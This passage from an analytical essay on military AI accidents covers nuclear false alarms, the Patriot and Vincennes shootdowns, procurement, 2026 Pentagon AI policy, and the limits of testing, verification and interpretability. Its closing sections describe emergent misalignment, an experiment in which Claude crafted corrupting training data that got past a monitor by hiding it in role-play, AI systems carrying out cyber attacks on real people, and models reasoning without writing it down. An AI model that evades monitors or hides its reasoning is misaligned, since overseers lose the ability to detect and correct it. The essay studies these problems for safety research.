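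Early on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon afterwards 200. Within two minutes the command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's screen showed nothing unusual because its data arrived by another route. NORAD's staff could not see the data they were sending out.

Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the incident, list three clues in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that led every command post to reject the data within minutes. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had different numbers. A duty officer at the Pentagon then called a formal conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But a conference of that type also required the Pacific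 Command to ready its airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Engineers installed a check for the error, but when the error came back on 6 June, the check did not catch it at once, and the bomber crews started their engines again. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He remained confident in the people reading the screens and wanted the repairs done "with a minimum of publicity". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the "total system worked properly", since people had corrected the machine.

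The repairs made after the failures of 1979 and 1980 were sensible. NORAD gave the test message a different format and added a display of its outgoing messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data before alerting crews. GAO judged the failures preventable, but made an exception for cases such as a radar mistaking a falling rocket body for a missile, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO's 1985 testimony to Congress, reported that false events had not stopped.

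### Petrov, 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm came at a much worse time, on 26 September 1983. Soviet fighters had just shot down a Korean airliner, and The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a US presidential advisory board later concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" that year. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported one American missile and then four more.

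Petrov told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm. Five missiles seemed far too few for a surprise attack, the satellite system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing, but he was still partly guessing. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames. His superiors did not reward him, and they reprimanded him for gaps in his log.

A high reliability theorist can point to Petrov as an expert on the spot who used good judgement. A normal accident theorist can reply that the outcome depended on who had the night shift, and that reprimanding such an officer does not encourage others to use their own judgement. Of these cases, Petrov's is the closest to the failure of a learned system, because the false alarm came from a scene the designers had not allowed for rather than from a broken chip or a stray tape.

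### How safeguards backfire

Sagan found more in the record to support Perrow. His most original evidence concerns redundancy. In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland. The bomber was serving as a backup to the base's missile-warning radar. Its crew was watching over the radar so that, if contact with it was lost, commanders could find out whether the cause was an attack or a fault. If the bomber had crashed into the base, it might have destroyed the radar and produced false signs of an attack.

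But redundancy also ended the alerts of 1979 and 1980. Infrared satellites and ground radars detect missiles by different physical effects, and staff could consult both. A backup helps when it fails for different reasons from the main system and people can compare the two. The 1980 message stream met neither condition, because all of it passed through one small computer whose output NORAD could not see.

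Conflicting goals explain much of the rest. A nuclear force must launch whenever the president orders it and never otherwise, and measures that serve one goal can undermine the other. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines even on data it knew to be doubtful, because bombers on the ground would not survive a real attack. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see such preparations, respond in kind and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

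Secrecy and blame hinder learning. After the 1979 alert, the State Department gave NATO allies a false reason for the fighters' launch. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when the alerts pointed to deeper faults in the command system's design. The evidence for this is mixed. Officials did talk about the chip, and by July 1980 nobody could reproduce its failure. But engineers also changed the message format and procedures, so they had learned more than the public explanation suggests.

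### What the absence of accidental war can prove

No accidental nuclear war has happened, which high reliability theorists can credit to good organisation and normal accident theorists to luck. To see why the record cannot settle which is right, let q be the probability that a serious false alarm ends in a nuclear launch. On the same assumptions as the earlier formula for accidents, the probability that n alarms all pass safely is (1 − q)ⁿ.

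Five nuclear false alarms all ended safely: Moorestown, November 1979, the two of June 1980, and Petrov's. If q, the chance that an alarm ends unsafely, were 45 percent, five safe outcomes in a row would still happen one time in 20. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only values of q above 45 percent. The same calculation for 250,000 carrier landings rules out a loss rate from wrong settings above about 1 in 83,000. The carrier studies thus rest on strong statistical evidence, but five nuclear false alarms are too few to distinguish a very safe system from a very lucky one.

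Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine warning-system conferences over 18 months about odd readings or changes to sensors, and another 147 about possible threats. Only four cases went up to the next level, and none reached the last one, which would have brought in the president. Staff therefore assessed a possible attack about twice a week, the kind of steady practice that La Porte's group admired. Such practice can also make people less alert. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 of a "complacency" about false alerts, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

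In 1994 Perrow, La Porte and Sagan debated the matter in an academic journal. Perrow welcomed Sagan's book as an improvement on his own theory because it paid more attention to power and group interests. In his reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte protested that his group had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents. He said they had described what some unusual organisations did and had not offered a recipe. The group's 1987 article largely supports him, since it says that the idea of normal accidents seems well grounded in experience. Sagan called for more study of the politics of safety.

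If La Porte is right, both sides expect some accidents but disagree about how far good organisation can lower p, the probability of an accident per operation, which will vary by activity. Later writers have tried to join the two theories. Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, asked how measures such as redundancy and training change a system's complexity and coupling. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) think the schools talked past each other because both confused reliability with safety. Strategic Air Command, for example, was extremely reliable at starting bomber engines, even when the warning was false. *Machine Failing* criticises both schools for considering systems only once they are in service, which leaves out how the military bought and designed them. Even so, Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds the debate's core arguments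 "remarkably stable".

The two schools also studied different kinds of work. A carrier crew may set the arresting engines as many as a thousand times a day, and a bad setting shows within seconds. Nuclear warning staff face a convincing false alarm perhaps once in a career, and secrecy keeps them from hearing about those that others have faced. High reliability methods plausibly work where people get many attempts and can tell quickly when one has gone wrong. Operators of military AI will usually get enough attempts, but they may have trouble recognising the failures.

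### Near-misses that leave no trace

A near-miss is a chain of failures that stopped short of an accident. An organisation can learn from one only if somebody notices it, records it and traces its cause. NORAD sometimes failed to record them. Its spokesmen thought that equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had kept records of these events before June 1980.

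The 1980 false alarm was easy to notice because random twos don't look like an attack. The 1979 one was harder, because the false data came from a simulation that engineers had built to resemble an attack, and only other sensors exposed it. A learned system's errors are more like the 1979 case. When a recogniser mistakes a lorry for a tank, it draws the same yellow box as around a real tank. The analyst can still check the video, but may miss the error if the vehicle is blurred or time is short. After a strike, the wreckage may not show what the vehicle was either. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns more generally that complex systems can contain feedback loops that operators do not know exist.

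Opaque systems can still give some warning, because a force can store their outputs even when the reasons for them are hidden. It could log every label that an analyst rejects, together with the video frame and the version of the model. Engineers could then run the same frame through the same parameters and usually reproduce the mistake, which NORAD did not manage to do with its chip or its test data. They would know that the model fails on that image, though they might not know why, or which other images would cause it to fail.

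The larger difficulty is that such a log contains only the errors people caught. Suppose a recogniser makes 100 false identifications a week and analysts reject 90 of them. The log shows 90 near-misses, and ten errors pass through to the next stage. If the analysts then grow tired or too trusting and reject only 50, the log shows 50 near-misses and 50 errors pass through. A commander who reads the log will think the software has improved, when five times as many errors are getting past the analysts. To tell whether the software has improved or the analysts are missing more errors, someone has to take a random sample of the labels analysts accepted and check them against evidence from another source, much as the duty officers of 1980 checked their screens against the radars.

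## The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns and the role of procurement

Sagan's false alarms all ended before anyone fired a weapon, but American air-defence crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two friendly jets in 2003. Their computers sorted radar tracks by written rules rather than machine learning, but writers on military AI often return to these cases. Scharre reads the 2003 shootdowns as normal accidents. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied in 2024 that people had known about most of the causes for years. He blames procurement, the process by which armed forces specify, buy and test their equipment.

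### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control van and several launchers, and it can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is a lot of other air traffic and mistakes are easier to make. Hawley, an army psychologist with over 35 years' experience of the system, had helped to show that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the army at first told crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on because ballistic missiles left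 too little time for anything else. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on it, but the warning had no effect, and the army then cut its crews' training and experience.

### Three incidents in 2003

A Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 as the aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence of events. As the pilot began to descend, the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery then sent a coded signal to the Tornado's IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder, which should have replied automatically but did not, most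 likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

The battery had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

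The sources disagree on the date and on how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry gives the time as 2.48 a.m. in Kuwait, when it was 23 March there but still 22 March in Greenwich, so both dates appear in print. Scharre's date of 24 March seems to be a mistake. The inquiry says the crew had about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at under ten seconds.

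A day or two later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover.

By then commanders still let batteries stay in automatic mode but had them keep their launchers on standby, so that people could check again before bringing a launcher to "ready" and allowing it to fire. On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a television investigation based partly on unnamed army sources, adds that several batteries seemed to be tracking the missile and that its predicted point of impact was one of them, Echo Battery. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers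 to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order amounted to a command to fire. The interceptor found no missile, and its seeker probably locked on to the nearest aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Riggs reports that the crews were euphoric because their radar showed that they had destroyed a missile.

None of the battalion's data recorders was working that night, according to Riggs. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings.

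### How rare the failures were

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives 54 batteries. Hawley and Scharre count 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 percent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. He evidently includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.

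Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. If every battery could have seen every flight, crews had at most about 2.5 million chances to make a mistake, which gives a rate of roughly one fatal mistake in 1.2 million. The system was therefore extremely unlikely to shoot down any given friendly aircraft, but nearly one in five of its targets was friendly.

Both can be true because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Riggs is right that there were hundreds of false missile tracks, a missile symbol on a Patriot screen was far more likely to be false than real. Yet the Defense Science Board found that training had taught operators to trust the software.

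### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down about four minutes after it appeared on radar, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks and classifies aircraft, had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

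Ding examines two explanations for this in *Machine Failing*. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude but not how fast the altitude was changing, so during a fight operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had pushed for a rate indicator in the mid-1970s and remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it. RCA had reasons to refuse, since the display was short of space, the shape of the radar beam made the calculation unreliable, and the navy had not asked for the indicator. Jaffe recalls that after RCA sent the navy its specification, the navy met with RCA once, for a few hours.

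The other explanation concerns track numbers, the labels that a radar system gives to the objects it follows. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, reconstructed what may have happened. The *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner 4474. A nearby ship, the USS *Sides*, had entered it as 4131, and Aegis automatically switched to that number. By the time someone on the *Vincennes* asked about 4474, the label belonged to an American aircraft that was in fact descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman.

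Neither explanation is certain. The crew may simply have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

### Scharre's reading

Scharre argues that the Patriot cases have the main features of a normal accident. The Tornado was lost only because the computer misclassified it, the IFF failed, and a human operator approved the shot. He thinks people could have managed any one or two of these failures. The F/A-18 case was more complicated. It involved radar interference, an order that had a greater effect than the officer intended, and a missile that hit a real aircraft for reasons that are still unclear.

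He grants that better design and training could have prevented the IFF failure and the crew's automation bias. But he mainly argues that with so many batteries and flights, even a very unlikely failure had plenty of chances to occur. He adds that if Patriot had kept firing with nobody able to stop it, the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew would probably have happened again.

Hawley also calls the shootdowns normal accidents, although he had warned about them 11 years earlier. An army investigator told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley explains that specialists are good at predicting the kinds of error an automated system will lead to, but very poor at predicting when the errors will happen or how many there will be. Perrow's definition requires a normal accident to be unforeseen, so whether the shootdowns qualify depends on how specific a forecast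 has to be.

### Ding's reply

Ding's analysis begins before a system enters service, when contractors write the specification. American military software has usually come from a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build to them, and operators try the result near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this process causes accidents in three ways, and he calls his alternative software development lifecycle theory.

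1. It produces displays and controls that confuse people under stress. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.
2. Developers have fewer chances to discover how crews will really use the system. In 1991 a Patriot missed a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because its clock drifted when crews ran the computer for longer than the engineers had expected.
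3. When operators do find a hazard, it stays in place because the design is too far along. The Patriot's poor IFF had shown up in exercise after exercise, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

Ding sets his theory beside the two older ones.

| | Lifecycle theory | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who matters most | Contractors and procurement officials | The force that operates the system | The force that operates the system |
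| When the key decisions fall | At the contract and specification, a decade or more earlier | After the system enters service | Partly in design, partly in service |
| How software fails | Developers do not hear from users | Operators lack the training to manage it | It adds complexity and tight coupling |
| What sets off the accident | A predictable problem that nobody fixed | A mistake that operators fail to contain | A new and unexpected interaction |

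The theories overlap more than this suggests. Ding himself writes that bad procurement can leave a force with a complex, tightly coupled system.

His third accident is the collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, which killed ten sailors. About an hour before the collision, the captain had switched the ship's touch-screen steering to a backup mode, in which crew at different stations could take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The navy had not consulted its own human-factors engineers when it modernised the system. Crews it surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly wanted mechanical controls back. The case also fits poorly with the high reliability school, which values experienced people who work around the rules, because the captain habitually used backup mode, which removed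 built-in safeguards, partly because some of the automatic functions made no sense to him.

Ding contrasts the shootdowns with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force scheduled the airlift with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which builds programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The software began to stall under the load of 2,627 flights. Within 12 hours, the developers had worked with the planners using the software to make several fixes.

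Ding's best evidence predates the accidents, so it can't be dismissed as hindsight. Congress's auditors finished their interviews about Aegis testing four months before the *Vincennes* fired, and they had already found that crews in trials could guess the direction and timing of the mock attacks. Ding's comparison of software development processes is much weaker. Waterfall was the usual way to build military software, so it must also have produced many systems that never killed anyone by mistake, and Ding does not count those. The Kabul case is a single 17-day operation. Ding acknowledges this limit and adds that rapid updating may not suit something like nuclear command.

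### Which theory fits which case

The Tornado shootdown fits Ding's account best. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft, and that the army neither fully fixed the software nor taught its crews about the problem. But the missing radio equipment and the unloaded codes were failures of preparation in the field, which high reliability theory addresses, and had nothing to do with how Raytheon, the manufacturer, wrote the software. The F-16 incident was also a failure of this kind if the crew really had left a weapon on automatic with nobody watching it.

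Ding grants that the F/A-18 loss fits Perrow's theory best, because false tracks from overlapping radars would have been hard to discover during development. Riggs gives reason to doubt that they came as a surprise. According to a leaked army report, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait. The crews in Kuwait then saw such tracks for weeks. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations centre shouting at them not to shoot, and soldiers later said they had nearly hit a navy F-18.

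Ding's concession is still right, but for a different reason. Nobody seems to have foreseen that an order to get ready would work as an order to fire. The problem came from the standby rule, which commanders improvised after the Tornado was lost to prevent another such accident, so consulting operators in the 1980s could not have caught it. Perrow's theory predicts this kind of failure, in which a safeguard creates a new and dangerous interaction.

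The same night also shows how much slack matters. Riggs reports that Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further back, saw the other F/A-18 in White's flight change to a missile on its screen. It too had orders to launch, but it was further from the supposed target, so its officers had more time. They checked the flight data and held their fire.

The *Vincennes* shootdown can be read either way. The missing rate display supports Ding's account, since an engineer had argued for one more than a decade earlier. But a track number also moved from one aircraft to another when two ships' computers exchanged data, which looks more like the unexpected interactions Perrow describes. Ding answers that designers should have added a warning for when a number changed. The *McCain* collision was mostly a design failure, made worse by a tired and poorly trained crew.

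After 2003 the army rewrote the Patriot's software to correct its faults. In a test around 2006, Hawley found that fratricides, and the conditions leading to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He attributed much of this to training, and Ding would say that the development process had not changed. During the war, the air force had used a cruder measure that certainly worked. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred the batteries from firing without its permission, and they fired nothing more in that war. Asking permission often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile, so this was safe only because no more missiles came.

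### Learned systems under the rules of 2026

Ding's remedy is to build software in short cycles and listen to its users early. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, agrees on paper. In its AI strategy of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth called for feedback from operators "within days not years" and ordered officials to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release.

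The same strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, took the same position. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

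There is a good case for some of this. The Patriot's known faults lasted for years partly because changing anything took so long, and even critics such as Kane and Chaudhry say the removal of many barriers is long overdue. They object that the Pentagon has not built the means to check what it now fields so quickly. In May 2025 Hegseth gave the operational test office seven days to cut its staff roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The office responsible for AI assurance has also lost staff. NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to it.

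Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI models and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable for them. By August 2026, the deadlines for all three had passed and none of them existed. The Pentagon had also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. The Pentagon relies largely on vendors' benchmarks. In the latest public test of Maven against human analysts, from 2024, the software identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and the analysts 84 percent.

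The 30-day rule may be a goal rather than current practice. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no defence official reported getting a security authorisation in under six months. The delay gives little protection against accidents, however, because reviewers check whether software endangers the network, not whether it can tell a tank from a lorry.

The Patriot's testers found the important faults, and then nobody fixed them. Under the 2026 rules, suppliers could replace a faulty model within weeks, but fewer independent people are looking for faults. Operators cannot fill that gap alone, because they can only report what they notice. In Kabul, the planners could see at once that their software had stalled. Echo Battery's crew, however, would have praised the system if asked for feedback that night, because they thought they had shot down a missile.

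Fast replacement also makes evidence harder to gather. To show with the usual 95 percent confidence that Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights without a shootdown, one and a half times as many as coalition aircraft flew in the whole campaign. Counting misclassifications, which are far more common than shootdowns, would take fewer flights, but those counts describe only the version tested. Engineers can add an altitude-rate display to Aegis without changing the rest of the program, whereas a new model from a supplier may behave differently on any input.

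Kane and Chaudhry therefore want independent centres to repeat the accuracy tests on every new version, using classified operational data and human analysts for comparison. They also want trials of how carefully operators check the output at wartime speed. They would still let security approvals go faster, but would bar a model from any targeting cell until tests against human analysts had shown it to be accurate.

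## Why a learned system's failures cannot be worked out from its design

Someone could have found the flaw in the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on paper, by comparing them with the flight path of a descending jet. Engineers can't check a learned tank recogniser that way, because even if they read every parameter, they can't work out which lorries it will label as tanks. They have to run it on pictures of lorries to find out.

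### What opacity means

A system is opaque when people who can inspect it still cannot say why it behaves as it does or what it will do next. Many writers use the word more loosely, for anything outsiders can't see into. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, traces this wider opacity to three sources: companies and states keep systems secret, most people lack the technical training to understand them, and the form and scale of machine-learning models prevent even experts from understanding them.

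Armed forces can reduce the opacity that comes from secrecy and lack of training. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) suggests checking that a contract gives the military the right to inspect and update a model. A force can also hire people who understand machine learning. But even an expert with full access faces millions of parameters, none of which has a meaning by itself. This section is about that remaining opacity.

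An image recogniser with fixed parameters is deterministic, so engineers can learn what label it will give any particular image by running it. But they cannot test every possible image, because a picture of a million pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, can take about 10^2,400,000 forms. A written rule may also apply to a vast number of inputs, but it sorts them by a few conditions that a reader can understand. Nobody has found a comparably short description of what a recogniser's parameters do.

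The argument that failures cannot be worked out in advance goes like this:

1. Engineers tell a learned system what they want through examples, not through a specification.
2. Many different models fit the examples equally well and behave differently on other inputs.
3. Reading the parameters does not yet reveal which of these models training has produced.
4. So people have to find the failures by trial.

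The "yet" makes this an argument about the present state of research, and a breakthrough in reading parameters would undo it.

### What the examples leave out

Engineers can specify part of what they want directly, without relying on examples. Browne and Bailey mention a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, which must stay out of no-strike zones. A programmer can write that rule as a test on map coordinates and place it outside the model, so that the munition will not attack inside a zone whatever the model's output, provided its position reading is correct. Kroll and colleagues would like to see more of this kind of design. They argue that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", because safety depends on the whole system and not on the model alone. This approach works well for many hazards, but it doesn't help determine whether a vehicle is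 a tank, because nobody can write the test that an outside check would apply.

The examples can also train a system to predict the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues describe software that decided which American patients should get extra care. Its developers used each patient's past medical costs as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias and still missed this. Such a fault is in the data, so every model trained on it will tend to share the fault, and a careful enough reader could find it beforehand.

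Even when the data are sound, a training procedure can be underspecified, meaning that it could return many models that do equally well on held-out examples (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). The model the engineers get then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the parameters' random starting values.

Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with only two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and a forecaster can learn only this rate from the case counts. If it is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data as well as β = 1.2 with D = 1. In both, cases double about every three and a half days. But the standard equations give a peak with 30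 percent of the population infected at once for the first pair and 1.5 percent for the second. However carefully forecasters fit the early data, they cannot tell which peak to expect.

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to image recognisers, which have millions of parameters. They trained 50 copies of a standard model, ResNet-50, on the same photographs with the same code, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. They also repeated the final stage of training 30 times, with different starting values, on a larger model already trained on 300 million images. Then they tested every copy on ordinary photographs, on the same photographs after severe corruption, and on objects photographed in unusual positions and settings. The figures are average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

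| Test images | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was little or no guide to how well it would perform on a given kind of image corruption, so engineers could not have used the usual test to pick out the more robust copies.

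The copies' disagreements over single images are more informative than the gaps between their scores in the table. A commander could fairly call a copy scoring 17 percent and one scoring 22 percent equally useless. Most of the loss in accuracy is shared by all the copies when conditions change, and anyone could have guessed that heavy pixelation would lower scores. But two copies of ResNet-50 chosen at random gave different labels to 16 percent of the ordinary photographs, although their overall scores were nearly the same. Two tank recognisers with identical test reports could likewise miss different tanks.

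The researchers found a similar effect in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that had not supplied any of the training images. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. When the researchers compared two copies closely, the confidence scores were about equally trustworthy on the four familiar cameras but clearly not on the fifth. A force that fits a new sensor to its drones faces the same problem.

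### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models have the same gap between examples and behaviour, and the results are stranger. Researchers gave several models further training on computer code with security holes in it. The models then produced text encouraging users to harm themselves and saying that AI should enslave humans, neither of which has anything to do with bad code. Broad misbehaviour that follows from training on one narrow kind is called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

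This result looks less strange as a case of underspecification, because the insecure code fits both a model that writes bad code but is otherwise normal and a model that misbehaves in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes later work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that different versions of this training converge on much the same internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and fits the training data better. If they are right, the choice between candidate models is not random and researchers may one day be able to predict it, but so far they have only explained a result they had already seen.

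An October 2026 experiment suggests that inspecting training data before use is not enough to foresee a learned system's failures. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training examples meant to corrupt a small research model without alerting an automated monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

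The experiment shows that a model can learn something harmful from data that a screening system classifies as harmless. It does not show that ordinary data often have this effect by accident, because the game was deliberately one-sided and the monitor is only one of several defences. An enemy trying to corrupt a military model would also be making a deliberate effort, though probably without the monitor to practise on.

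### What a proof can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Where it works, it is far better than testing because one proof covers more inputs than anyone could test.

Formal verification has worked on small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a software tool to verify parts of an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used 45 networks, each with 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Engineers know what those inputs mean, so they could specify properties the networks should have, such as how they must rate "no turn needed" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The tool proved some of these properties and found inputs that violated others.

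Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which is an open question, no method can settle every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. This is a worst-case limit, and many real networks are easier.

Later tools have handled image networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove much weaker properties. The typical one is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to one particular image x₀ and to every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a small amount ε. In practice ε is often a few brightness steps out of 255. If x₀ shows a tank, a photograph of the same tank from another angle changes most of the pixels by more than that, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

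Browne and Bailey say that techniques for verifying certain AI behaviours are improving, and better tools may well handle larger networks. The greater obstacle is that a proof needs a statement to prove, and nobody can write "this image contains a tank" as a formula. Verification can therefore rule out some particular kinds of misbehaviour in a recogniser, but it cannot certify that the recogniser identifies objects correctly.

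### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Its most impressive result on this question concerns emergent misalignment. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler model that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features", many of which correspond to ideas people can recognise. Researchers compared the features before and after the bad training and found some they called "misaligned persona" features. According to *Follow the Gradient*, the activity of these features predicts whether a model will show the broad misbehaviour, and researchers can change the behaviour by changing the features.

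The researchers made that prediction from a model's internals, which is evidence against calling learned systems complete black boxes. But they knew which failure they were looking for. If a force does not suspect that its recogniser confuses fuel tankers with rocket launchers, it has no reason to look for the feature responsible.

Other tools read out what a model is representing partway through its work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, the Jacobian lens. The original averages over many positions in a text, some of which are noisy enough to spoil the average. The new version groups similar positions and in effect discards the groups that give poor readings. It picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the results like preliminary ones shared at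 a lab meeting.

The more ambitious goal was to take a model apart fully and describe how the pieces produce its behaviour. Success would have overturned the claim that parameters do not reveal which model training has produced. Two leading teams have since put other work first. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), and Anthropic's team reported a similar shift a year later. Neither announcement shows that the old goal is impossible. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives urgency as a main reason, because AI systems, including Claude, have misbehaved in notable ways, including cyber attacks on real people and systems, and the causes need to be found.

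Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey also reports that this easier method is becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

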